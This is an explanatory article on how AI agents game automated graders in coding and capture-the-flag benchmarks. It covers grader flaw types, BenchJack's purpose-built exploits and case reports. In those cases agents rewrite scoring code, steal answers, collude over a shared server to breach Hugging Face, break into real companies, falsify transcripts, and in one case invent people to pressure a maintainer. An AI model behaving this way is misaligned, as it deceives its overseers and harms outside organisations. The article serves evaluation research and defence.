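# Specification gaming of automated graders in agentic coding and capture-the-flag evaluations

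## How coding and capture-the-flag agents are graded, and what counts as gaming the grader

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Developers, governments and outside testers measure agents on programming and hacking tasks partly because a program, called the grader, can check the results at scale without a person reading the work. The grader checks only what its designers wrote into it, and agents sometimes pass in ways the designers did not intend. They tamper with the tests, fit their code to them, look up the answer or leave the environment that the rules confine them to. Researchers call this specification gaming, reward hacking or cheating. Published rates range from under 1% to well over half, partly because models and tasks differ, and partly because studies define gaming differently and divide by different totals.

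### A coding task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for many later coding benchmarks. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem began as an issue, a written bug report or feature request, that somebody later resolved. The agent receives the issue text and the repository, meaning the project's complete code as it stood before the fix. Issue texts average 195 words. Repositories average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the human fix changed about 33 lines on average, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the job.

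The agent submits a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix; every task has at least one. Regression tests passed before the fix and should still pass after it, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model has no access to these tests and passes a problem only if all of them pass.

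In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues pasted selected files into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch without touching the project. Agents now work inside the repository. A harness, the software that runs the agent, sets up an isolated computer with the project on it, gives the agent tools, and passes its work to the grader. The agent can read, change and run what it finds on that computer. According to *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, the weak point is that the tests run on a repository the agent controls. Evaluators therefore usually restore the original test files before grading, so that the agent's edits to them have no effect. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, goes further by grading with a clean source tree and its own checking code.

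Neither precaution protects the answer, because the fix is already available in newer releases of the library, on GitHub and sometimes in the repository's own saved history. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, gave agents internet access to install software packages when it ran SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers vetted by hand. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had used that access to read the repaired code.

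Some benchmarks show the agent more of the grader than SWE-bench does. On the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, the model can read the entire scoring function, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Other designs fall in between. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents 70% of the test cases and held back the rest.

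Tests can pass incorrect fixes and fail correct ones. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not reliably solve, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

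### A capture-the-flag task

In capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or analyze a file, to find a secret string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) turns 40 challenges from four competitions into tasks for agents. One task's target is a small website whose login requires several one-time passwords. The agent works on a separate machine and can reach the live site only over the network. It also has a copy of the site's source code, which contains a dummy flag, while the real flag is on the target server. The intended solution is to read the code, find the login details left in it and a flaw in the password check, use both against the live site, and submit the string obtained. The grader awards 1 if that string matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

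Setups vary slightly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, allows three submissions per challenge and ignores capitalization. Guessing is still very unlikely to work. CAISI found that every model it reviewed tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

A flag is therefore hard to fake, but submitting the right one doesn't prove that the agent broke into the server. An agent that copies the flag from a walkthrough on the web submits the same characters. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file that the evaluators had accidentally left accessible. Other hacking benchmarks don't use flags. CVE-Bench names a known vulnerability in a piece of software and asks the agent to exploit it, and the grader checks the target server for an agreed effect, such as a new file or a failure to respond.

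Hacking tasks require the agent to break into systems, so they also need rules about which systems it may access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives each of its tasks a defined scope and rules that limit the intended solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists attacking the machine the model is running on and probing the evaluation software for the answer among the common breaches. Because these breaches take much the same skills as the task itself, the grader's verdict cannot distinguish them from an honest solution, and someone has to check which machine the agent attacked.

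### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The problem is older than language models. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they had collected around 60 examples. In one, designers wanted an agent to finish a race quickly in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, but they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. They had trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. That score is called the "reward", hence the term "reward hacking". Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes reward hacking to training on proxies, such as passing unit tests in place of working code, which can teach a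 model to satisfy only the proxy.

METR notes in a footnote that "reward hacking" fits evaluations badly, because a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. METR suggests that the model learned in training that cheating is rewarded, and that the habit carries over because evaluation tasks presumably resemble training tasks. METR also notes that the boat-racing agent had no notion of what its designers wanted, whereas a current language model can usually describe the intended solution and may game the task anyway. This is a reason to include the model's intent in the definition of gaming, but evaluators disagree about whether to do so.

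### Types of gaming

An agent can fit its code to the tests by returning the right values for the cases they cover, even though the code would fail in real use, or by disabling whatever raised the error. CAISI found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, passed a SWE-bench Verified task by disabling an internal check that failed under certain conditions, without fixing the underlying fault. Agents can fit their code to tests they haven't seen. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes agents that reason about what hidden tests probably contain and tailor their patches to match.

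A cruder method is to alter the tests or the scoring code. METR observed o3 replacing a task's evaluation function with one that always returned a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI saw several models edit test files, but the edits had no effect because the harness restored the original files.

An agent can retrieve the answer from online walkthroughs, newer versions of the code, the repository's history, or files that the task's developers left behind. This can look much like ordinary work, since programmers routinely look things up.

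Finally, an agent can act outside the permitted environment by attacking its host machine or the systems that run the evaluation. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing failures in running computer systems, reports that an agent in an earlier version of the benchmark found a flaw that let it run its own code on the grading machine.

CAISI sorts its cases into two categories. *Grader gaming* means satisfying the grader without doing the task, which includes both fitting code to the tests and altering the tests. *Solution contamination* means passing with information that the agent should not have had. An escape from the environment can fall into either category, depending on whether the agent uses its access to change the score or to read the answer. The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Restoring the original test files does not stop an agent from downloading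 the fix, and an agent without internet access can still write code that only satisfies the tests.

CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from training data contamination, in which the model was trained on the benchmark's answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes or problem statements from memory. An agent that remembers a fix doesn't need to look it up, so the transcript, the record of everything it wrote and did in the run, may show nothing improper.

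### Three definitions and a crashed server

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". Whether an agent cheated therefore depends on what the evaluator intended. NIST's background page to the same work adds that an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule, and that CAISI does not try to determine whether the model understood what the evaluators expected.

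AISI defines cheating as a model trying to reach its goal by a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or that the rules expressly forbid. The attempt does not have to succeed, and AISI does not use the term to imply that the model meant to deceive.

In its 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR counts behaviour as gaming the grader if it improves the model's performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows.

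The three agree on an agent that rewrites a scoring function but differ on a case from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. One task called for a specially formatted request that would use a known vulnerability to trap the target server in an endless loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked whether the server was unresponsive, so it recorded a pass. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the instructions did not say that models had to use the specified vulnerability.

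CAISI classed GPT-4o's flooding of the server as grader gaming, because the task was meant to measure whether a model could exploit a specific vulnerability. Under AISI's definition the run probably does not count, since the server was the assigned target and no rule forbade flooding it, though one could argue that any other method of attack was out of scope. Under METR's definition, the answer depends on whether a success check that accepts any crash is a bug, which GPT-4o exploited, or just a loosely written goal, which it met without breaking a rule. Only CAISI ruled on the case; the other two verdicts are readings of the published definitions. CAISI has since added a rule to the prompt that a crash by any other means will count as a failure. The same flood would then be cheating under all three definitions, so a clearer rule can raise the count of rule-breaking even when the model's behavior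 is unchanged.

A run can also count as cheating under AISI's definition but not under CAISI's or METR's. Suppose an agent attacks the machine it runs on, gains nothing, and then finds the flag by the intended route. CAISI's definition does not cover the run because the pass still measures the right skill. METR's does not cover it either, because it requires cheating to improve the agent's performance, and the attack did not.

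Individual studies use other definitions. Gomez counts any run in which the agent edits a test file or hardcodes an answer as gaming, even if its solution turns out to be correct, but does not count runs in which the agent only reads the tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unearned" pass as any pass that does not reflect the intended capability, including wrong work that a weak grader accepted. Its narrower category, a "violation", requires evidence of a concrete mechanism, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. METR counted runs in which the agent searched for stored answers that did not exist, reasoning that training might have instilled the behaviour, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether this is really cheating.

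### What the published rates measure

Evaluators who agree on every case can still publish very different figures because they count different things. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and tries to game the task in 30 of them. The gaming works in 12 of those runs, which pass, and the other 18 fail. The agent doesn't try to game the task in the remaining 70 runs, and it passes 48 of them.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
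|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | runs with an attempt at gaming ÷ all runs | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Successful gaming | runs passed by gaming ÷ all runs | 12 of 100 = 12% |
| Gamed share of passes | runs passed by gaming ÷ all passed runs | 12 of 60 = 20% |
| Pass rate | all passed runs ÷ all runs | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| Solve rate | runs passed without gaming ÷ all runs | 48 of 100 = 48% |

The last three are tied together:

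$$\text{solve rate} = \text{pass rate} \times (1 - \text{gamed share of passes})$$

The solve rate can be calculated from a benchmark score and the gamed share of passes for the same runs. With a score of 0.60 and a gamed share of 0.20, it is 0.60 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.48. An attempt rate can't replace the gamed share, because it doesn't show how many attempts worked. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) confirmed gaming attempts in 2.5% of a small coding agent's runs and found that none had any effect, so the solve rate equalled the pass rate.

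The gamed share of passes also depends on how hard the tasks are. If the same agent gets harder tasks and passes only 8 runs fairly, but still games 12, the gamed share rises from 20% to 60% even though the agent cheats no more often. Difficulty therefore matters when interpreting figures such as the one in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 article from the coding-tool company Cursor, which reports that one model retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on a difficult benchmark. Sources also differ in what they measure. AISI counts attempts, while Hamin and Edelman report successful gaming as a share of all runs. Luo and colleagues report the share of passes that were unearned, which they call the integrity gap. When they compare models, however, they count tasks and mark a whole task if even one of several passing runs contains a violation, which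 pushes the figure up for an agent with many tries.

The formula counts every gamed pass as a failure, so the solve rate can understate ability, because an agent that copied a fix might have managed the repair unaided. Undetected gaming can inflate the rate. The formula also leaves honest failures unchanged, even when a faulty test rejected a good solution. Gomez corrects for these rejections too, by having separate validators check the disputed answers.

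An evaluator could instead drop the gamed passes from the count, which in the example gives 48 out of 88, or 55%. METR compared the same three choices when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with a very large margin of error when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

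## Security audits of the graders

Researchers can test a grader before an agent fools it by submitting work that solves nothing and checking the score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, inspected agent benchmarks by hand and found implementation flaws in more than half of them. One of these flaws let an agent that did nothing pass 38% of the airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, as Kang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. A real agent's score on those tasks therefore has to be compared with 38%, not zero.

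### Near-perfect scores with no task solved

In spring 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent solely to get the highest possible score without doing any task, and tested it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that the agent scored 100% or very close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general-purpose assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (which sets tasks on a desktop computer).

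The same group automated this kind of audit with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*). BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code to find how a run starts, where the scoring happens and where the agent's output reaches the grader. It then checks for eight kinds of flaw, which the group compiled from past incidents, and records how serious each flaw is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible.

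The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, without changing its code beforehand, and use only the information and actions available to a model under test. Without these rules the result would be trivial, since anyone who can rewrite a grader before the run can get a perfect score.

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues chose. It got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, its harder successor SWE-bench Pro, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks. It scored below 90% on AgentBench because the tasks vary too much for one exploit to work on all of them. The score on OSWorld was 73% in the earlier audit and above 90% in this one, so a low score may only mean that nobody has found a better exploit yet.

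Two details weaken the numbers a little. Some of the near-perfect scores may be projections, because the procedure allows a trial on a sample of at least five to ten tasks when a benchmark is expensive to run. BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks, but this count is much weaker evidence than the working exploits because it comes from the scanning stage, which lists suspected flaws before they are confirmed.

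These percentages give the share of tasks that a purpose-built exploit can pass, not how often agents game the grader. No agent under test took part. BenchJack could study the whole benchmark in advance and was instructed to cheat, advantages that an agent under test usually lacks. A result of 100% proves that somebody could fake the score, but it does not show that any published score is false.

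### Misplaced trust

Most of the serious flaws arise because the grader relies on something the agent controls. The table lists the eight kinds of flaw that Wang and colleagues distinguish, with the number of benchmarks in which each made the main exploit possible. Four benchmarks appear twice because their exploits depended on two flaws.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
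| No isolation | The grader runs in the environment where the agent worked, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. | 4 |
| Reliance on untrusted output | The grader takes test results or scores from files or programs that the agent could have altered. | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can open the reference answers, on its own machine or at a public address. | 2 |
| Running the agent's input | The grader executes text from the agent as if it were part of its own program. | 2 |
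| Loose matching | The grader accepts an answer that merely contains the right words or numbers. | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some submissions avoid a failing mark although nothing has checked the work. | 1 |
| Unprotected LLM judge | A language model does the grading and may follow instructions that the agent puts in its answer. | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights. | 0 |

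In SWE-bench Verified, restoring the original test files is not enough to prevent tampering, because the tests still run inside the agent's copy of the project. Other files the agent added remain there, and some can change the results the grader reads.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easy the benchmark is to cheat. BenchJack found fairly few isolation flaws, but each tended to make every task in the benchmark exploitable at once. Gaps in the scoring logic were common and mostly needed a separate exploit for each task. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, although they make the other flaws worse.

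None of the ten benchmarks tests hacking, where the problem may be harder to avoid. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that a hacking test's environment has to be more secure than its target. If the target is a carefully vetted cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an ordinary Linux system, breaking out of the test may be easier for an agent than finding the flaw in the library.

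### Secure graders with wrong tests

A grader that no agent can tamper with may still grade solutions incorrectly. Discussions of gaming sometimes confuse these two problems, as with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the tests, but OpenAI mainly found that the tests reject correct solutions.

OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138, out of 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description covers only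 one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the described fix and failed. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are also faulty, but nothing in the audit suggests that it is near 59%, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have faults. This selection also made the audit a bad way to find lenient tests, since o3 would probably have consistently passed problems whose tests accept poor fixes, and those problems would not have been in the sample.

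Overly strict tests lower honest scores and reward models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, shows that it remembered the parameter from the library's release notes.

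OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader search than the first audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of those broken. Software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

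This time the reviewers did find lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Lenient tests could account for part of this. Some of the rest may come from lucky guesses about what the tests required or from memorised answers, although OpenAI had found much less evidence of memorisation here than in SWE-bench Verified.

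Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found similar problems in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 28 of the 89 tasks had defects. Version 2.1 included repaired versions of these tasks, and scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The largest gain listed in the release notice (Terminal-Bench, 2026) was for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. On balance, the defects had lowered scores, and had done so fairly evenly across agents, since the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

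Before releasing version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench made another round of repairs, fixing 19 tasks from version 3.0 that gave inconsistent results or had badly specified instructions or checks. They removed eight more, including two with quality or platform problems they could not resolve and two whose solutions had become public. Only the public solutions bear directly on gaming, since the other faults make scores less accurate even when nobody cheats.

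### Patching and isolation

Wang and colleagues also tested how well graders can be repaired. They had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks using BenchJack's findings, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but the second run usually found new ones, and only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues say this is because a patch cannot separate an agent from a grader when the benchmark is designed to run both in the same environment.

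Repair went better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena, which tests agents on websites. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were hackable, and OSWorld and WebArena reached zero. Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, and OSWorld's earlier jump from 73% to more than 90% is a reason not to treat one attacker's failure as conclusive. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that evaluators give an agent a fixed budget, say $10,000, to break the benchmark. If the agent fails, and honest solutions cost less than the budget, a high score is more likely to reflect ability.

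Instead of patching a grader, a benchmark can move it out of the agent's environment. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the grader in separate containers (isolated software environments). When the agent finishes, the harness copies only its output to the grader's container, so the agent's other changes don't reach the grader. The maintainers can also correct a faulty grader and regrade the stored output without rerunning the agent. Before accepting a new task, they test it with an agent that tries to cheat. BenchJack's near-perfect score in its attack on Terminal-Bench was on an older set of 89 tasks, so it doesn't apply to the new design.

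Agents in Terminal-Bench 3.0 may use the internet, so separate containers do not hide answers published there. The maintainers tell agents not to look for solutions to the specific task and call this "surprisingly effective". CAISI's repair to its version of CVE-Bench was also only an instruction, the rule against crashing the server by other means. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish relying on the agent's good behaviour from building limits into the environment. They consider such reliance the wrong basis for a security benchmark, because such a benchmark tests whether an agent can think like an attacker.

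In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how much extra computing time isolation takes. They gave agents three machine-learning jobs (predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of a text) and left the scoring script in the folder where the agent worked. With no protection, a scripted attack succeeded in every run, both by altering the score and by reading the test data during training. Stopping both required two protections: scoring with a clean copy of the script kept outside the folder, which alone stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data, which alone stopped only the reading.

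Atinafu and Cohen then ran two small language models on the same tasks without telling them to cheat. The models edited the scoring code in half of their runs, and the outside copy made those edits useless. It also raised the median running time by 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the two protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the gap to the working agents' repeated evaluations, each of which triggered further trusted checks. A benchmark that grades once, at the end of a run, would therefore probably slow down by closer to 2%, though nobody has published a measurement for a large coding benchmark such as Terminal-Bench.

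## Case reports from coding and capture-the-flag evaluations

Case reports describe agents that gamed an evaluation, or tried to, without being asked, unlike the agent behind BenchJack's near-perfect scores, which was told to cheat. The most detailed reports are good evidence of the conditions in which gaming occurs because they describe the task, the flaw in the setup and the agent's reasoning. But evaluators write up the runs that surprised or alarmed them, which makes the reports unreliable evidence of how often agents game evaluations.

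### Cases without outside victims

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a test of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on a capture-the-flag task whose target machine had failed to start. The agent searched the network for the machine and found the controls of the evaluation's host, which a configuration error had left open. It used them to launch a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI considered this harmless troubleshooting but noted that the agent had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more access than the task gave it.

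The first well-known coding case followed in February 2025, when Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced a system that rewrites programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Programmers who tried the rewritten code found that some of it ran slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the grader that let code pass without a real check of its output. The company withdrew the affected speedups and strengthened the grader.

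METR described a similar case that June. One of its tasks asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast GPU program, which the grader timed and whose output it compared with a correct answer it had already computed. o3 submitted code that found and returned the grader's copy of the answer, and that also kept the grader from measuring the real running time. METR's staff were checking for implausibly high scores, and the program appeared to finish almost instantly. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where such scores had appeared. They found many more attempts to game the grader, many of which had failed and so had not produced high scores.

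METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its gaming plans matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. o3 gamed tasks repeatedly, in 0.7% of its runs on one of METR's task sets and a far larger share on another. METR excludes the successful gaming it detects from its published capability results.

In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents had found fixes for their assigned issues by searching the projects' commit history, which still included changes made after the issues arose. The benchmark's maintainers responded by removing the later history. Unlike o3's trick, this one did not produce an unusual score. The patch was correct, and a reviewer could tell where it came from only by reading the transcript.

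These coding agents could all have attempted the task honestly, but in the case AISI singles out from its own tests, a configuration error had made the task, a hacking exercise, impossible to solve. AISI found the model so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems, and has since tightened its own.

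### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 7, 2026, OpenAI resumed testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a software vulnerability and requires the agent to obtain a flag using only that vulnerability. Some targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the benchmark developers' estimate that 30–40% are. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

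OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for several days, and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared server. Some agents began leaving messages for one another on that server, and a previously unknown flaw in it gave them a way onto the internet. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes roughly 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

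OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login details they had found exposed online to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed it on July 16. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a separate break-in by agents into OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents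 had stored. On July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run using the shared server to pass messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI found signs that somebody had gained administrator access, so it replaced the server, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing. Within about a day the agents had found another way to exchange messages. The research model had practice at this because part of its training took place while an earlier message board was in use.

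The agents generally understood that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. METR found that they joined the attack anyway because they expected the results to help with cheating and were inclined to help their "peers". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

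OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the research model five days later. It has since restricted outgoing network connections from its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It is also building tools to let staff halt an evaluation quickly.

### The dispute over motive

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it said the agents were trying to get test solutions, which they had guessed Hugging Face might hold. It gave the same explanation in its technical report in August. Two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident for METR and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

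According to METR, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags within hours of setting up their main message board, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and they inferred from it that the grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the specified vulnerability. They spent days looking for a way to make a fake solution look genuine, and hoped to learn more about the check from records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

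METR's reading fits the evidence better for the attack as a whole. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. OpenAI's reading has more support early on, when agents asked one another for evaluation material hosted on Hugging Face, and the 700 agents may have had different motives. In CAISI's terms, the attack was solution contamination on OpenAI's reading and attempted grader gaming on METR's. Protecting the answers better would have done little to prevent the attack, because the agents already had every flag, and removing the impossible tasks would probably have done more.

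The figures that evaluators usually publish would barely reflect the incident. METR concluded that by July 13 the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader, so the attack may not have produced any gamed passes. Some agents ruined their own runs in experiments meant to help the others. Those runs would count toward the rate of attempted gaming, but not toward the share of passes that were gamed.

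METR's findings also have weaknesses. The three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

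The transcripts are also not fully reliable. METR found that agents falsified some recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open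 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after working out that the application was unrelated to the exercise.

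The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It has since added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that test its models without safeguards.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told that everything around them was simulated, but it later revised this view. To assess the models more fully, Anthropic restarted them from points partway through the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued to attack when the edits made a simulation less plausible, and stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that the internet was real. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better,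 and attacked less often when the transcript contained hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

The first search had also missed a case. In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. One contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had tried to abort its task but couldn't. This brought the total to seven runs, the earliest of which went unnoticed for about seven months. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

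Whether these runs count as gaming is debatable. Claude was looking for the flag as instructed, but in the wrong place. Breaking into an unrelated company was unlikely to earn a pass, so CAISI's and METR's definitions probably exclude most of the runs. AISI's definition includes them if the task was limited to the fictional network, but that limit was not in the prompts.

### AISI's test of Mythos 5

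AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, it carried out 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

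AISI has found no resulting harm, but it considers several cases close calls because only an alert human prevented harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of July 28, and staff had stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI had general security monitoring but no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, and it is now building one. It is also limiting internet access and adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

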